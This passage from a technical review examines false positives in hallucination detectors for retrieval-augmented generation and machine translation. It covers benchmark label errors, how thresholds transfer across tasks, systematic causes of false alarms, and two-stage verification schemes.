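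This could reverse the comparison of verifiers. Many of the roughly 500 supposedly clean answers that GPT-6 Sol flagged may contain unsupported text. Perplexity Decider flagged only about 55 of the supposedly clean answers, so it must have missed more than 600 of the 676 newly found cases. Its recall would drop from 69% to about 44% at best.

The added labels include small errors. One source reports an illness among 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), which becomes "100 passengers and 5 crew" in the answer. Another source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", which becomes "John Doe". Yu and colleagues attribute this change to the model's knowledge of the common placeholder name. They put 8% of the 3,540 added passages in this category, compared with 39% for unsupported generalizations.

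The new labels are open to doubt because a language model chose which answers to review, and the reviewers were developing their own detector. However, an earlier re-annotation had a similar result. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 RAGTruth answers, and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

Better labels do not remove all false positives. Yu and colleagues' detector splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one. With GPT-4o mini checking the claims, the detector's precision and recall on the new labels imply that it flagged nearly 40% of the supported answers. With GLM-4.7, it found 99% of the hallucinated answers but flagged about three quarters of the supported ones.

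When a detector flags text that annotators marked as correct, it can be impossible to tell without a careful review whether the detector raised a false alarm or the annotators missed an error. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that edited 83.5% of 176 answers that RAGTruth marks as clean. These edits would all be false alarms if the labels were right, but three language models, asked to judge the same answers before editing, found hallucinations in 74% to 98% of them. The edits may have removed real errors or damaged correct answers.

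Labels from language models can err in the opposite direction. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to mark unsupported passages in new answers to RAGTruth prompts, and checked a sample. The model mainly erred by marking too much, especially in question answering and descriptions of data. A detector that correctly left a wrongly marked passage unflagged would be counted as missing a hallucination.

Trained people also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators who had completed two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

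Summarization benchmarks have similar problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to search for doubtful labels in several benchmarks, including the CNN/DailyMail part of AggreFact. Five researchers checked the results and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. *Verify with Caution* (2025) says that labeling errors may have confounded its comparison of verifiers, and that human annotators sometimes saw different information than the verifiers did.

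### Does a threshold carry over?

A detector can rank outputs well on a new task but still flag far too many of them because its old threshold no longer suits the data. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on translations of artificially damaged sentences and then tested the detectors on natural translations. The false-positive rates below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | Test set | AUC | Hallucinations found | Other translations flagged |
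|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution classifier | German–English | 0.914 | 76% | 9% |
| Contribution classifier | English–Chinese | 0.965 | 86% | 5% |
| COMET-QE | German–English | 0.824 | 71% | 22% |
| COMET-QE | English–Chinese | 0.894 | 99% | 77% |

COMET-QE had a higher AUC on the Chinese translations than on the English ones, but its threshold flagged most of the Chinese translations that had no hallucinations. The contribution classifier's threshold transferred much better, at least between these two test sets.

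Verifiers have the same problem. Liu and colleagues had jev flag an answer whenever it gave a probability above 50%. Its false-positive rate was 14% when it checked answers against their sources but 56% when it checked whether answers followed instructions.

*HalluScan* (2026) chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 in one subject area and applied them in others. Thresholds from areas with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such areas, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where 5 of 200 answers were hallucinated. That is hardly better than flagging all 200 answers, which would give an F1 of 0.05.

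Bouke chose a new threshold for the likelihood gap on each benchmark, so the results don't show how well a single threshold would work across all of them. A new threshold may not be enough for trained classifiers. Onyshchuk and colleagues trained one on attention features from CNN/DailyMail summaries, and it did worse than guessing on XSum.

Such a classifier may have learned quirks of its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution (2025)* warns that RAGTruth may contain artifacts that correlate with its labels. The benchmark contains one randomly sampled answer per model and prompt, so a hallucinated answer may not be what the model would usually write.

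### Why supported text looks suspicious

Wrong labels and thresholds aside, the methods have several systematic causes of false positives:

| Cause | Example of supported text | Measure most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A correct date that the scorer already knows | Likelihood gap |
| Common phrases | "Kingdom" after "the United" | Source contribution and likelihood gap |
| Short outputs | "Kemet." | Sequence log-probability |
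| Repeated evidence | A warranty period that appears in two passages | Leave-one-out drop |
| Legitimate additions | "Al's shop" as a translation of "Al's" | Probably source contribution and likelihood gap |

Neither *HalOmi* nor Bouke counts how often each cause occurs, so it is unclear which matters most. The answer would also depend on the task, since memory should matter most for short factual answers and least for translation.

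For additions, the rate also depends on how the benchmark defines hallucination. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* let annotators label a sentence "Supplementary", which counts as faithful. RAGTruth counts any content that the source does not support as a hallucination. Flagging the same addition could therefore be a false alarm in the first benchmark but correct in RAGTruth.

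### Finer scoring and second checks

Scoring single sentences improved the ranking in Bouke's tests, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. The RAGTruth answers in that sample have about seven sentences each. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, about 30% of fully supported answers (1 − 0.95⁷) will have at least one sentence flagged.

Yu and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind when they compared splitting answers into claims one sentence at a time with reading the whole answer before splitting it.

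| Task | Sentence by sentence: precision, recall | Whole answer: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 73.5%, 89.2% | 75.5%, 83.0% |
| Summaries | 66.8%, 82.9% | 71.6%, 77.0% |
| Descriptions of data | 87.7%, 98.3% | 90.2%, 94.3% |

Working sentence by sentence found more hallucinated answers in every task, at the price of lower precision.

Another remedy is to pass only the flagged texts to a verifier. Suppose ALTI+ flags 1,800 of 100,000 translations, 90 of them correctly, as in the earlier example, and a verifier confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the verifier makes different mistakes from ALTI+. The verifier would leave 81 correct flags and about 85 false ones, raising precision from 5% to 49%, and would check less than 2% of the translations. Bouke proposes this kind of two-stage check for the likelihood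 gap but leaves it to future work.

A verifier should be good at clearing false alarms caused by memory, because it compares the text with the source regardless of how the model produced the text. It may be worse at clearing legitimate inferences. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), 41.4% of a verifier's errors on a collection of scientific claims came from excessive caution, in which it rejected claims unless the source explicitly stated every part of them.

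A second check also has to clear flags without adding new ones. In Yu and colleagues' system, a language model checks each claim against parts of the source, then checks every claim again against the whole source. The second check raised recall from 88.1% to 92.0% on their relabeled version of RAGTruth but lowered precision from 81.1% to 78.1%.

Liu and colleagues tested a different arrangement on RAGTruth, in which Perplexity Decider judged all the answers and jev took over those Perplexity Decider was least certain about. Balanced accuracy rose by 2 percentage points to 84.6%, higher than GPT-6 Sol's and at a small fraction of its cost. This works only if the first model is less certain when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first model because it gave at least 90% confidence to 69% of its wrong verdicts across the five kinds of error in the study.
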